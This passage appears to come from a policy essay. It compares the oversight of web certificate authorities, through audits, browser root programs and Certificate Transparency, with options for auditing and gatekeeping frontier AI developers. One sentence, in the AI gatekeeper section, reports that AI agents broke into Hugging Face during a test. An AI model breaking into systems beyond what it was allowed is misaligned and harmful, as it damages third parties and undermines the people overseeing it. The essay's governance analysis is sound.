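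The accounting profession has also tried to improve the audits. In a presentation to browser makers and CAs, WebTrust (2024) reported that its guidance for auditors was now over 175 pages long. The guidance included new material on using software to search a CA's certificate database, which avoids the weakness of small samples. WebTrust's sample detailed report has a section on the auditor's tests and their results, so that a root program can see how the auditor reached a conclusion. But narrow criteria can't excuse every failure. Mozilla rejected all audits from one Ernst & Young office, which suggests that it thought the auditors were partly to blame.

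Timing also limits what auditors can see. A-SIT's *Audit Attestation VIG-25-035* (2025), an ETSI audit of an Austrian CA, covers the year to 31 March 2025 and lists two audit dates, one on site in April and one remote in June. The assessors presumably spent more time than that on documents, but they saw most of the year only through records. DigiNotar's network must have been badly separated for some time, though, so an audit months earlier could have found the problem if anyone had tested the network as an attacker would.

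### Would continuous checks have worked better?

In his August 2026 essay "From Periodic Audit to Continuous Assurance", Hurst argues that periodic audits cannot keep pace with systems that keep changing, and that AI may at last make continuous checking practical (as summarised on his blog, Unmitigated Risk, 2026). He had earlier described how this might work. Software would compare a CA's policies with the rules, check its change logs and flag anything odd, taking over routine work that accounts for up to 30% of a manual audit. Human experts would investigate what it flagged. Hurst also expects auditors to find it harder to ignore a machine's finding than a private doubt.

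This would help catch faults that appear between audits, and a program that examined every certificate would not miss rare faults. It would also counter what Hurst calls "automation asymmetry", in which CAs use software to produce more polished paperwork than an auditor can read. But somebody has to choose and configure the auditing program. A CA that picks its own auditor could also pick a lenient program, and an AI reading polished paperwork might be fooled as easily as a person.

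At eMudhra in 2025, automated monitoring detected the faulty revocation lists within about a week, but the people who received the alert accepted the first reasonable explanation and fixed the symptom. Continuous checking would have caught the keys only if someone had thought to include a test for small numbers, or if the alert had made someone curious enough to examine the keys.

### What a different payer might have changed

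The table gives a judgement on each case, assuming that the new payer kept the same audit rules.

| Failure | What could have exposed it sooner | Would a different payer have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | Attacking its network as an intruder would | Only by buying a deeper test |
| NIC | An auditor approved from outside its department | Not unless the approval changed too |
| WoSign | Searching its certificates for suspicious dates | Plausibly, if the payer also chose the auditor |
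| CrossCert | Comparing issued certificates with its records | Plausibly, for the same reason |
| eMudhra | Comparing its public keys with small multiples of G | Probably not |

WoSign is the strongest case for changing who pays auditors, because it was hiding things. An auditor working for the browser makers would have had less reason to accept a convenient answer, and Mozilla could have asked it to look into particular suspicions, though WoSign might still have deceived the auditor. In the other cases, the auditor mainly needed a better test or a different supervisor, and changing who paid would have helped only if the new payer insisted on those.

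Evaluators embedded at AI developers deal with the timing problem better than an annual audit does, but they are still likely to miss a fault that nobody has told them to look for. Outsiders are less likely to catch such a fault in AI than in certificates, because they have nothing like the public certificates that Wayne worked from. Whoever pays for AI evaluation could therefore set aside part of the money for people who choose what to investigate, or reward useful discoveries after they are made. Software companies already reward discoveries through bug bounties, and Mozilla's record of the eMudhra case includes a request to consider the report for a bounty.

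## How did browser makers come to enforce the rules, and where does their power end?

The web's original design left certificate authorities (CAs) to police themselves. According to Zeltser, it assumed that CAs would not issue fraudulent certificates and that the list of trusted roots would stay stable. In 2011, DigiNotar's failure led browser makers to remove a root altogether for the first time. Audits kept missing serious problems after that, so browser makers came to rely more on public evidence and on their own rules and penalties.

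### Getting onto the list and staying there

A CA applies to each root program separately. Under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), an applicant needs at least one complete audit, a root key less than five years old and an auditor's evidence of how it made that key. Google also asks whether the CA's value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of trusting it. Chrome drops roots whose keys are more than 15 years old, and a company that buys a CA cannot assume that Google will continue to trust that CA.

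The CA must also follow the Baseline Requirements, minimum rules that CAs and browser makers agree on in an industry group called the CA/Browser Forum. These rules cover, for example, how to test control of a domain and how fast to revoke a faulty certificate (within 24 hours if the fault is serious, otherwise within five days). No single member, including Google, can grant an exception. But Google can set stricter rules for the list of CAs that Chrome trusts, so a CA that persuades the forum to reject a rule may still have to follow it to stay on that list.

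When a CA breaks a rule, it must publish a report on Mozilla's public bug tracker, however minor the error seems. If it misses a deadline for fixing the problem, it must file a second report about the delay. Google can also demand a report. SECOM (2026), a Japanese CA, says Google demanded one in August, after one of SECOM's certificates had extended Chrome's trust to another company's CAs without Google's approval.

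CAs routinely make errors. Mozilla (2024) analysed 136 incidents that were open between January and late May of that year, including some at well-known CAs such as DigiCert, GlobalSign and Sectigo. Root programs therefore judge a CA largely by how candidly it explains its errors and how quickly it fixes them.

### How Certificate Transparency works

For years, nobody outside a CA could see what it had issued. Google proposed Certificate Transparency (CT) in 2012 to change this. CT consists of public logs to which operators can add certificates but from which they cannot secretly remove any. It works in four steps:

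1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a draft to at least two logs.
2. Each log returns a signed and dated promise to publish the draft, usually within a day.
3. The CA puts these promises into the finished certificate.
4. The browser checks the logs' signatures and refuses the certificate if they are missing.

A CA cannot forge a log's signature, so it cannot make a certificate that works in these browsers without submitting it for publication.

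To make tampering detectable, the log's software computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of every certificate. It joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left, which it signs. Altering or deleting any old entry would change that final hash. Doubling the number of certificates adds only one more round of pairing, so the operator of a log with a billion entries can prove that a particular certificate is in the log by supplying about 30 hashes (2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion). Anyone can check the proof without downloading the log.

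Chrome at first required logging only for extended validation (EV) certificates, then applied the rule to all new certificates in 2018. Safari, Edge and Firefox now have similar rules.

CT lets strangers find a CA's mistakes without the CA's permission or money, though it does not prevent those mistakes. The owner of a domain knows which certificates it ordered, while an auditor reading the CA's records may not. A researcher can search millions of certificates for an odd pattern instead of checking only a sample. In effect, anyone can do a back-check like the ones that exposed Gujarat's auditors.

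### Rejecting only new certificates

Removing a root breaks every site that depends on it. If a CA is unreliable but not an immediate danger, a browser maker can instead set a cut-off date and reject only certificates issued after it. Once the older certificates have expired, which took at most 398 days in 2024, the browser maker can remove the root without breaking any sites. Mozilla used a cut-off date against WoSign and its subsidiary StartCom in 2016, and Apple also acted against both.

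WoSign's backdating exposed a weakness in relying on cut-off dates, because the CA writes the issue date on each certificate. For this reason, Ayer (2024) judged in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* that Firefox's cut-off dates offered almost no protection against a dishonest CA. Chrome now uses the earliest date on which a log operator committed to publishing the certificate, which the CA cannot backdate.

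In an emergency, browser makers can block individual keys. When Google learned of eMudhra's guessable keys in October 2026, it sent Chrome a list of keys to reject, which took effect without an update or a restart, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026).

### Symantec, which was too large to remove at once

In September 2015, Google learned of a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Thawte, a Symantec brand, had issued it, and it appeared in the CT logs only because Chrome already required logging for EV certificates, as SecurityWeek reported. Symantec said its staff had made it for internal testing.

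After an investigation, Symantec disclosed 23 test certificates affecting five organisations. Google's engineers then found several more "using only the Certificate Transparency logs and a few minutes of work", according to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015). Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016, long before it required this of other CAs.

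The CrossCert certificates that Ayer found in January 2017 led to a much harsher response. By March, Google had found that Symantec had given at least four outside organisations the means to issue certificates. But Symantec was too large for Google to ban at once. It had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates as of January 2015. It also accounted for 42% of Firefox's certificate checks, although busy sites inflate that figure. Google feared that a sudden ban would produce so many warnings that people would learn to ignore them. A browser maker acting alone also risked being blamed, since users would see a site fail in its browser and work in another.

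Google's first proposal was therefore gradual. Chrome would limit the lifespan of the Symantec certificates it accepted, lowering the limit from 33 months to nine over six releases. New certificates could last at most nine months. Symantec's EV certificates would lose their special display immediately, for at least a year.

Four months of public discussion produced a different plan, which Markham (2017) forwarded to Mozilla's mailing list in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*. Symantec would hand over certificate issuance to an independently run operation by December 2017. In April 2018, Chrome would begin rejecting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and that October it would reject all the rest from Symantec's old systems. The June 2016 cutoff came from the earlier penalty, which had required Symantec to log every certificate it issued after that date, so outsiders knew much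 less about the older ones.

Google originally wanted to act on the oldest certificates in August 2017, and Mozilla suggested December. Google chose April 2018, partly to give site owners more time and partly because many companies freeze changes to their systems at the end of the year. The delay left Chrome's users relying for longer on certificates that Google thought Symantec had issued without adequate controls.

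Symantec decided to sell its certificate business rather than rebuild. In August 2017, it announced that DigiCert would buy the business for about $950 million in cash and about 30% of DigiCert's shares (Symantec, 2017). Symantec had paid $1.28 billion for it in 2010, according to eWeek's *Symantec Selling SSL Certificate Business to DigiCert for $950M*, so Symantec's owners may not have lost much, depending on what the shares were worth. Browser makers drove Symantec out of the trade, but DigiCert still valued its customers and brands.

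Many customers were slow to move, even though DigiCert replaced their certificates for free. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla Delay Distrust with Continued Symantec Certificate Use* reported that in July 2018, 3.5% of the million most popular sites still had certificates that browsers were about to reject. The figure was still above 1% when Mozilla put off the last step by one Firefox release, a decision it explained in *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust*. Chrome finished removing trust in the certificates that year. Browser makers had shown that they could punish one of the largest CAs without breaking the web, but it took them three years from the discovery of the google.com certificate.

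### Entrust, which lost trust without a break-in

In 2024, Google rejected Entrust, one of the oldest CAs, on grounds that did not include a break-in or an attack on users. The trouble began when Entrust discovered, after an alert from Ryan Dickson of Google's root program, that about 26,668 of its EV certificates lacked a required link to its policies, according to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024). The omission was unlikely to harm visitors, but the rules required Entrust to revoke the certificates within five days. By 1 May, weeks after that deadline, it had revoked only 55% of them, by Mozilla's count.

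Entrust blamed both confusion about the rules and difficulties for its customers. It reported in *Failure to revoke OV TLS* (2024) that it had also decided not to revoke 6,008 other certificates, which conflicted with its own policy because of misplaced text in the policy document.

Mozilla (2024) called the original errors relatively minor but said Entrust had made them much worse, partly by deliberately continuing to issue faulty certificates for a time. Entrust had promised to improve after similar incidents in 2020. Mozilla asked Entrust to submit a detailed report with measurable commitments by 7 June.

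On 27 June, Google announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from November. It cited six years of compliance failures and broken commitments in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024). Mozilla made a similar decision a month later. Wilson (2024) wrote in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* that the promises in Entrust's latest report were not meaningfully different from those it had broken.

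The browser makers' position makes sense, though ending a CA's business over a missing link may seem harsh. A CA may one day have to revoke thousands of dangerous certificates in a few hours, and its response to a harmless error is a good test of whether it can. Entrust's difficulty in revoking certificates within five days was therefore more worrying than the error that required the revocation.

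Google called its decision firm but said that Entrust might regain trust if it showed real change (Dickson, 2024, *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*). In the meantime, Entrust arranged to vet customers for another CA, SSL.com, which would issue the certificates and be responsible for any mistakes. By January 2025, Entrust had sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, according to a discussion on Mozilla's mailing list, *Sectigo acquires Entrust business* (2025).

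### Decisions in 2025 and 2026

Google has since taken similar action against several smaller CAs. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) explains its decision on Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Firmaprofesional's *Chrome Root Progam Policy* (2026) covers a Spanish CA's breach of a technical rule. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* deals with eMudhra's remaining root in Chrome after Google removed the one above the weak keys.

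| CA | Ground | Notice | Outcome in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025 | Repeated compliance failures and unmet promises | Two months | Rejects certificates logged after 31 July 2025 |
| Firmaprofesional, 2026 | Intermediate certificates not reserved for websites | 90 days from detection, under Chrome's policy | Phases out the root |
| eMudhra, root above the weak keys, 2026 | Eight guessable private keys | None | Blocked the keys the same day, then removed the root |
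| eMudhra, remaining root, 2026 | Unconvincing answers about how it handled its keys | Less than four weeks | Rejects certificates logged after 16 November 2026 |

How much notice a CA got depended more on the immediate danger than on how badly it had behaved. Google acted because eMudhra had not shown that the keys under its remaining root were sound, although Google had no evidence that they were weak.

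### Five conditions that made enforcement work

These cases suggest why browser makers could act when auditors had not. Five conditions held:

1. The enforcer acts for relying parties. Browser makers want their users to reach the right site, and the attack on Gmail users in 2011 harmed Google as well.
2. The enforcer controls something the CA needs. A CA that Chrome rejects has little to offer an ordinary website.
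3. The enforcer sees evidence cheaply. CAs have to log certificates and report their own errors, and volunteers do much of the searching for nothing.
4. The enforcer can replace the CA. Symantec's and Entrust's customers could buy a certificate that worked equally well from someone else.
5. The CA does not pay the enforcer. Google and Mozilla lost no fees when they rejected Entrust.

This is an inference from a few cases in which all five conditions held at least partly, so we cannot tell how much each condition matters. There are some hints, though. Browser makers removed DigiNotar before CT existed, so they could act on a disaster without easily gathered evidence, but a case like the one against Entrust would have been much harder to build without public incident reports. Symantec, which was difficult to replace quickly, got far more time than eMudhra did.

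### Browser makers have interests too

Google runs its own CA, Google Trust Services, so it sets rules for its competitors. In a 2017 discussion on Let's Encrypt's forum, sahsanu's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, one participant half-jokingly suggested that this was why Google had acted against Symantec. Another thought Symantec's rule-breaking was the more likely reason, and the evidence supports that view. Symantec's business went to DigiCert, not Google. Mozilla also agreed that browsers should stop trusting Symantec's certificates, and it had no commercial CA to promote, though it had helped to found Let's Encrypt.

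Microsoft also runs both a root program and a CA. In July 2025 its CA found that 784 of its certificates lacked a field that its own policy required, according to Microsoft's *End Entity Certificate Mis-issuance against CPS (BasicConstraints)* (2025). The error resembled some of Entrust's early ones. Microsoft had to report it on Mozilla's public tracker like any other CA, so outsiders could object if Microsoft received special treatment.

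Browser makers' commercial interests can also make them too lenient. Users notice immediately when a site stops loading, but they rarely notice that their browser trusts a careless CA. A browser maker that is too strict may therefore lose users to a more permissive rival, which is one reason Google and Mozilla tried to coordinate the dates when they would stop trusting Symantec's certificates.

Besides punishing mistakes, Google uses its position to change technology. Pogorelec (December 2026) reported in *Chrome's March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* that Google intends to make Chrome stop trusting CA keys of one type, ECDSA P-256, in March 2027. Google wants to prepare for quantum computers that could forge signatures. Even if the CAs that use these keys have broken no rules, their customers will have to replace certificates or lose visitors to a full-page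 warning.

### CAs' complaints and the case for smaller penalties

Symantec angrily disputed Google's account of its failures. One blog post, *Symantec deserves a certificate for shouting about Google*, described Symantec's reply as "exaggerated whining and chest-beating". Entrust told Mozilla more politely that it was disappointed and would keep improving. CAs also complain that strict revocation deadlines hurt customers who have usually done nothing wrong, because their sites stop working.

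Some critics think root programs are too lenient with most CAs because their main penalty is so severe. *Beyond Distrust, what can a root program do?*, by an engineer who has worked on a CA, argues that a browser either trusts a CA fully or not at all, and that CAs which miss revocation deadlines therefore usually suffer no consequences. A large CA may even be "too big to fail". The engineer proposes three lesser penalties:

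- Browsers could limit how long the CA's new certificates last, for instance to 180 days, then 90, 30 and finally ten, so that faulty ones expire sooner.
- They could stop the CA from issuing EV certificates until it handles incidents better.
- They could bar it from the most important parts of the web, such as addresses ending in .com.

The engineer's premise is too strong, because Google rejected Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock without accusing them of malice. Browser makers had already considered some of these ideas. Google's first plan for Symantec included shorter certificate lifespans and the loss of Extended Validation (EV) status, and its 2015 logging requirement was also a lesser penalty.

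Smaller penalties would still be useful, because a CA is more likely to believe a threat that the browser maker can carry out with little harm to itself. They would also let a root program act after a few missed deadlines instead of waiting for dozens. But customers may leave any CA under a public penalty, especially if they have to replace its certificates every ten days. A lesser penalty could then drive a CA out of business almost as surely as distrust would, but more slowly. Flexibility can also be valuable. Let's Encrypt once failed to revoke certificates on time, but browsers continued to trust it, and the incident led to a system that tells websites when to renew early.

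### When root programs disagree: the Fina case

Each root program makes its own decisions, so an attacker can look for the most permissive one. According to Cloudflare, Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare runs a free service at that address that looks up domain names for users. Anyone who held one of the certificates and its private key, and could divert the traffic, could have posed as the service to software that trusted Fina.

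Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing, much as Symantec had said in 2015. Cloudflare concluded that Fina had not properly checked who controlled the address. The certificates were in public logs, but nobody raised the alarm until 3 September 2025, when the security researcher Youfu Zhang posted about three of them on a Mozilla mailing list, as CyberInsider reported.

Microsoft met all five conditions reasonably well. It had users to protect, a list that Fina wanted to be on, access to the logs, plenty of other CAs, and no evident need for Fina's money, but it trusted Fina anyway. The conditions make enforcement possible, but somebody still has to decide to investigate and then act.

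Microsoft has been slower than its rivals in other cases. Microsoft (2025) set 16 April 2025 as its cut-off for new Entrust certificates, about five months after Chrome's. Under its timetable, Microsoft begins the removals it initiates only in February and August, although it blocked eMudhra's weak keys within three days. Google observed in 2017 that neither Microsoft nor Apple announced changes of trust in advance, which made it harder for others to coordinate with them.

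### Software that follows no browser

Many programs that make secure connections without a browser, such as mail servers, use copies of Mozilla's list. Ayer surveyed popular sources of these copies before Mozilla's cut-off date for Entrust and found that most could not apply the date correctly, because the usual file format had no place for it. Most of the affected software would keep accepting new Entrust certificates, and some would reject old ones that were supposed to keep working.

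When other software copies a browser maker's list of trusted CAs, a careful compromise can therefore turn into either no penalty or an immediate ban. Most of the software that copies these lists also doesn't require Certificate Transparency (CT). Companies can also add private CAs to the browsers on their own machines. Chrome doesn't require those CAs to log certificates, because its CT requirement covers only the roots it includes by default (DeBlasio, 2026, *Change to Chrome's CT policy*).

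### Who gave browser makers this authority?

Google and Mozilla gained the power to decide which CAs the world should trust by making popular browsers. Nobody elected them to do this, and few people choose a browser for its list of CAs. Under its policy, Google makes these decisions at its "sole discretion". In the Symantec case, it invited public comment through the process it uses for changes to web technology, but it skipped that process's usual approval step and treated the matter as a decision about its own product.

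The European Union has challenged this arrangement. In 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs), which include the verified identity of the site's owner and come from companies that national authorities supervise. Supporters argued that Europeans should be able to see who runs a website, and that a few mostly American organisations should not be able to overrule European law on whose certificates to accept.

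Hundreds of security researchers objected in an open letter in 2023. They feared that a government could use an approved CA to intercept people's traffic, and that browser makers could no longer reject that CA or demand more of it than the law did. The final regulation, adopted in 2024, kept the duty to recognise QWACs and show the owner's identity. But its preamble leaves browser makers free to choose how they secure connections. They may also take precautionary measures if they have substantiated concerns about a certificate's security. They must report these measures to the authorities, who can investigate and ask them to stop.

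The researchers' worry was reasonable. A government that supervises a CA may also run it, as India's did with the National Informatics Centre, or want favours from it. Browser makers have a better record than auditors of acting against careless CAs, and have less reason to protect them. But that record does not settle who should have the power. Google's decisions are easier to defend because it publishes its rules, much of the evidence is open to anyone, and CAs can answer in public, but a CA has no independent body to appeal to other than a court.

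## Who could do for AI what browser makers did for the web?

A gatekeeper for AI would have a harder job than a browser maker, partly because a judgement that a model poses little risk is much harder to disprove than a certificate. Outsiders can usually prove that a certificate is faulty. Cloudflare knew it had not ordered the Fina certificates, and Wayne signed messages with eMudhra's keys. But suppose an evaluator puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year. If that is right, there is a 90% chance of ten years without one, and if the true figure is 5%, the chance is still 60%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the evaluator was right.

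Since a gatekeeper can't wait for proof that a safety judgement was wrong, it would need rules whose violations are easy to prove. These could cover what an evaluator must see, how quickly a developer must fix a problem and which incidents it must report. Google rejected Entrust for breaking rules of this kind, without showing that any web user had been harmed.

Outsiders also have much less to examine in AI than they do with web certificates. Fortune (2026) reported a complaint that the public sees only what AI companies choose to disclose and can't know whether different companies evaluate risks consistently. Outsiders can't search a developer's unpublished tests the way Ayer searched public logs to find Symantec's unauthorised certificates.

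A third difference is that there are only a few frontier developers. Symantec's customers could switch to another CA, but a hospital that has built software around one model may need months to test another. A sales ban would hurt many customers who had done nothing wrong, and the developer could keep using the model internally. A gatekeeper would therefore need smaller penalties, such as delaying the developer's next release.

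Finally, AI can harm people who never used the product. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. DigiNotar's victims used browsers, so browser makers had a reason to protect them. No company's users include everyone an AI system might harm, and a government's citizens come closest to including them all.

### Seven possible gatekeepers

The table gives a judgement on how well seven candidates meet the five conditions that helped browser makers enforce their rules.

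| Candidate | Acts for people at risk? | Has a hold on developers? | Sees evidence cheaply? | Can users cope if it acts? | Takes no money from developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Partly. They want a good name but profit from heavy use. | Yes. Large models need vast computing power, though some developers own theirs. | Partly. They see how much computing a developer uses, but seldom what for. | Partly. Customers would have only a few rivals to turn to. | No. Developers are among their largest customers. |
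| App stores | Partly. They protect phone users but not bystanders. | Partly. Developers can still sell through websites and to businesses. | No. They review apps, not training or internal use. | Yes. Phone users can download another chatbot. | No. They take a share of many subscriptions. |
| Large business customers | Partly. They protect themselves and their clients. | Partly. One lost contract rarely matters, but many would. | Partly. They can ask for an audit report before they sign. | Partly. Switching models takes time and testing. | Yes. They pay the developer. |
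| Government purchasers | Partly. They answer to the public but also want powerful tools. | Partly. Developers want public contracts but can survive without them. | Yes. They can make access a condition of the contract. | Partly. Agencies may have come to depend on one model. | Yes. They too pay the developer. |
| Insurers | Partly. They care about the harms they would have to pay for. | No. A developer can usually operate without cover for AI risks. | No. They struggle to verify a customer's safeguards. | Yes. Refusing cover doesn't interrupt the service. | No. They earn premiums. |
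| Courts | Yes. They can compensate anyone with a valid claim. | Yes. They can award damages and order changes. | Partly. They can compel disclosure, but slowly and at great expense. | Yes. A judge can choose a narrow remedy. | Yes. The state pays judges. |
| Rival developers | No. They gain from a competitor's trouble whether or not it is dangerous. | No. Most have no control over what a competitor sells. | Partly. They can test a released model as any customer can. | Partly. They could take on some of the customers. | Partly. Google sells computing power to Anthropic. |

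Cloud providers have the strongest hold over AI developers, because even a model used only inside the company needs computing power. They also have the worst conflicts of interest. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI. Google and Microsoft also build their own models. Google's root program has a similar conflict, but its rules and much of its evidence are public. If a cloud provider cut off a developer, few outsiders could tell whether it had acted for safety or for profit.

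Courts look best in the table, but they usually act only after someone has been harmed. The injured person then has to discover and prove that an AI system was responsible. The threat of damages may still make developers more careful, so courts are more useful for backing up another gatekeeper than for replacing one.

Insurers could act earlier if they had better information. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that they currently can't see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify what customers said about their safeguards.

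Customers could have more influence if they acted together. If banks, hospitals and public agencies bought only from developers that had passed an audit by an approved evaluator, a failed audit could cost a developer much of its income. Somebody would still have to decide which evaluators to approve, as root programs do with certificate authorities on behalf of web users.

### What the first audit laws require

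Governments have begun to require or encourage outside checks, but they leave much of the choice of evaluator to developers. The table compares an Illinois law, a Connecticut pilot and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a guide to complying with the AI Act.

| Question | Illinois | Connecticut | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor? | The developer | The developer, from up to five approved organisations | The developer |
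| Who pays? | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | The law doesn't specify | The Code doesn't specify, but the developer must provide adequate resources |
| Who may reject the assessment? | No agency has an express power to do so | The state can withdraw an assessor's approval | The Code gives no such power, but EU officials can test the model themselves |
| What does failure cost? | No set penalty for a bad report, but fines for breaking the law | Loss of a certificate that might help in court | No set penalty for a bad result, but fines for breaking the AI Act |

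Illinois's governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of them to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises.

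The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it and made the required disclosures. The framework must cover ten subjects, including security and internal use, but the developer chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass an honest audit. A Fathom employee makes a similar point in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, arguing for a "crash test" of the product instead of a check on whether the company kept its word. Fathom, a non-profit, promotes the kind of organisation that would run such tests.

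The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials also receive the redacted copy, but have no general right to the full version. Another clause covers cases where they have it. The attorney general could sue a developer whose auditor lacked the required skill or independence, but can't refuse the audit as a root program can.

Illinois's fines are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even the larger fine is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest developer the law covers. Developers must also file a disclosure statement before operating in the state, but the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The same part of the law makes developers share the state's administrative costs, which amounts to a small levy on the industry, but the levy doesn't fund audits.

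Connecticut's pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the state approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that certify AI models. Each IVO proposes which harms it will cover, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it. Developers can choose whether to take part, according to Fathom.

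Certification may help a developer in court. If someone sues over an injury or property damage that the certificate covers, the developer can use the certificate as evidence, unless the developer behaved recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction that the IVO required. The developer can't use the certificate to defend itself in enforcement cases brought by the state.

The state can withdraw an IVO's approval if a certified model causes the type of harm the IVO was meant to prevent and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. This resembles Mozilla's decision to reject audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office. But a developer whose IVO lost approval could keep selling its model. State officials must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts, and rare harms may not have appeared by then.

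The EU has larger penalties. The AI Act is binding, and although signing the Code is voluntary, most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the European Commission. The Code's safety chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, requires them to have independent outside evaluators test their most advanced models, with two exceptions. One is for a model at least as safe as another that has already gone through the process or that predates the Code. The other is for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. That developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

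Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that few evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, so the second exception could matter a good deal. Anyone who paid to train more evaluators would make it harder to use. Interface, a think tank, had recommended a similar exception alongside an official accreditation scheme. The Code sets qualifications for evaluators but leaves developers to judge who meets them.

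The Code's definition of independence rules out an evaluator that depends financially on the developer. An ordinary fee might be acceptable, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would presumably not qualify. Developers may not store or analyse an evaluator's test questions without permission. But they need to publish only summaries of their own risk reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk.

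Since 2 August 2026, EU officials have been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order corrections. They can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million.

Illinois was the first US state to impose an audit requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California has a transparency law but no equivalent requirement. A California bill, SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a state-accredited private body. In October 2026, CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported that California still wanted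 mandatory audits.

### Licensed private regulators

IVOs are one version of an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed with a co-author from Anthropic in *Regulatory Markets*. The government would decide what safety outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to pay one of those regulators for oversight, and the government would hold the regulators to account. Supporters think legislators understand the technology less well than developers do, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. Private regulators could hire specialists, change their methods quickly and compete to find better ones.

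The main objection is that developers would shop for a lenient regulator. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that current IVO proposals invite this, because developers would typically both select and pay the organisations that certify them. Suppose five IVOs each have an independent 60% chance of refusing a dangerous model. A developer that can apply to all five has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of finding one that will approve the model, even if all five are honest.

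A proposal by Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, seems especially likely to let developers shop for lenient standards. As *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes it, participation would be voluntary, and developers that met at least one licensed body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If approval from any licensed body brought the same protection, developers would have as little reason to pay for a strict body as websites had to pay for a careful CA.

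Supporters can reply that the state would set a minimum standard and revoke the licences of bodies that fell below it. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* accepts that only government can set a minimum for everyone, and gives emissions levels and accident rates as examples of outcomes government could specify. This works well when results arrive steadily. A state could count how often certified chatbots gave dangerous medical advice and compare the IVOs that had approved them. It couldn't compare IVOs by their record on catastrophes, because a lenient IVO and a strict one might both go ten years without a catastrophe.

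Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested another answer, a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select" their auditors, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. The Gujarat experiment similarly took away the plants' choice of auditor by assigning auditors at random.

### What a licensing state would have to do

Illinois requires audits but has little control over the auditors. Connecticut controls its IVOs but doesn't require developers to use them. The EU can impose serious fines but lets each developer pick its evaluator. A state that wanted to do what browser makers did would need to combine these powers and add others.

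A body in this role would first have to set the same minimum standard for every licensed evaluator, covering access, methods and results. It could then assign evaluators to developers itself, or at least limit how long a developer could keep the same one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would assign auditors neutrally.

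The state would also need to read full reports and have a second team repeat some of the tests. It should be able to reject a poor audit and order another without immediately punishing the developer, which may have cooperated fully. If a developer had broken the rules, the state could start with closer supervision or a delayed release and reserve a sales ban for immediate dangers.

A state could also offer developers an independent appeal, which browser makers don't offer. This would help protect developers from political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of US agencies. An official might punish a developer for its politics, or protect one that the government depends on. Either would be easier to spot if the state published its rules and the reasons for its decisions.

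### What could a public log contain?

Certificate Transparency let outsiders do much of the checking of web certificates. A public log of AI evaluations couldn't reveal as much, but it could show which evaluations had taken place and on what terms. Ideally, the developer and the evaluator would each log the work when they agreed to it. If they waited for the results, the developer could leave out the tests that went badly.

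The log could cover:

- **Tests:** the evaluator, the payer, the dates, the exact version of the model and what the test measured.
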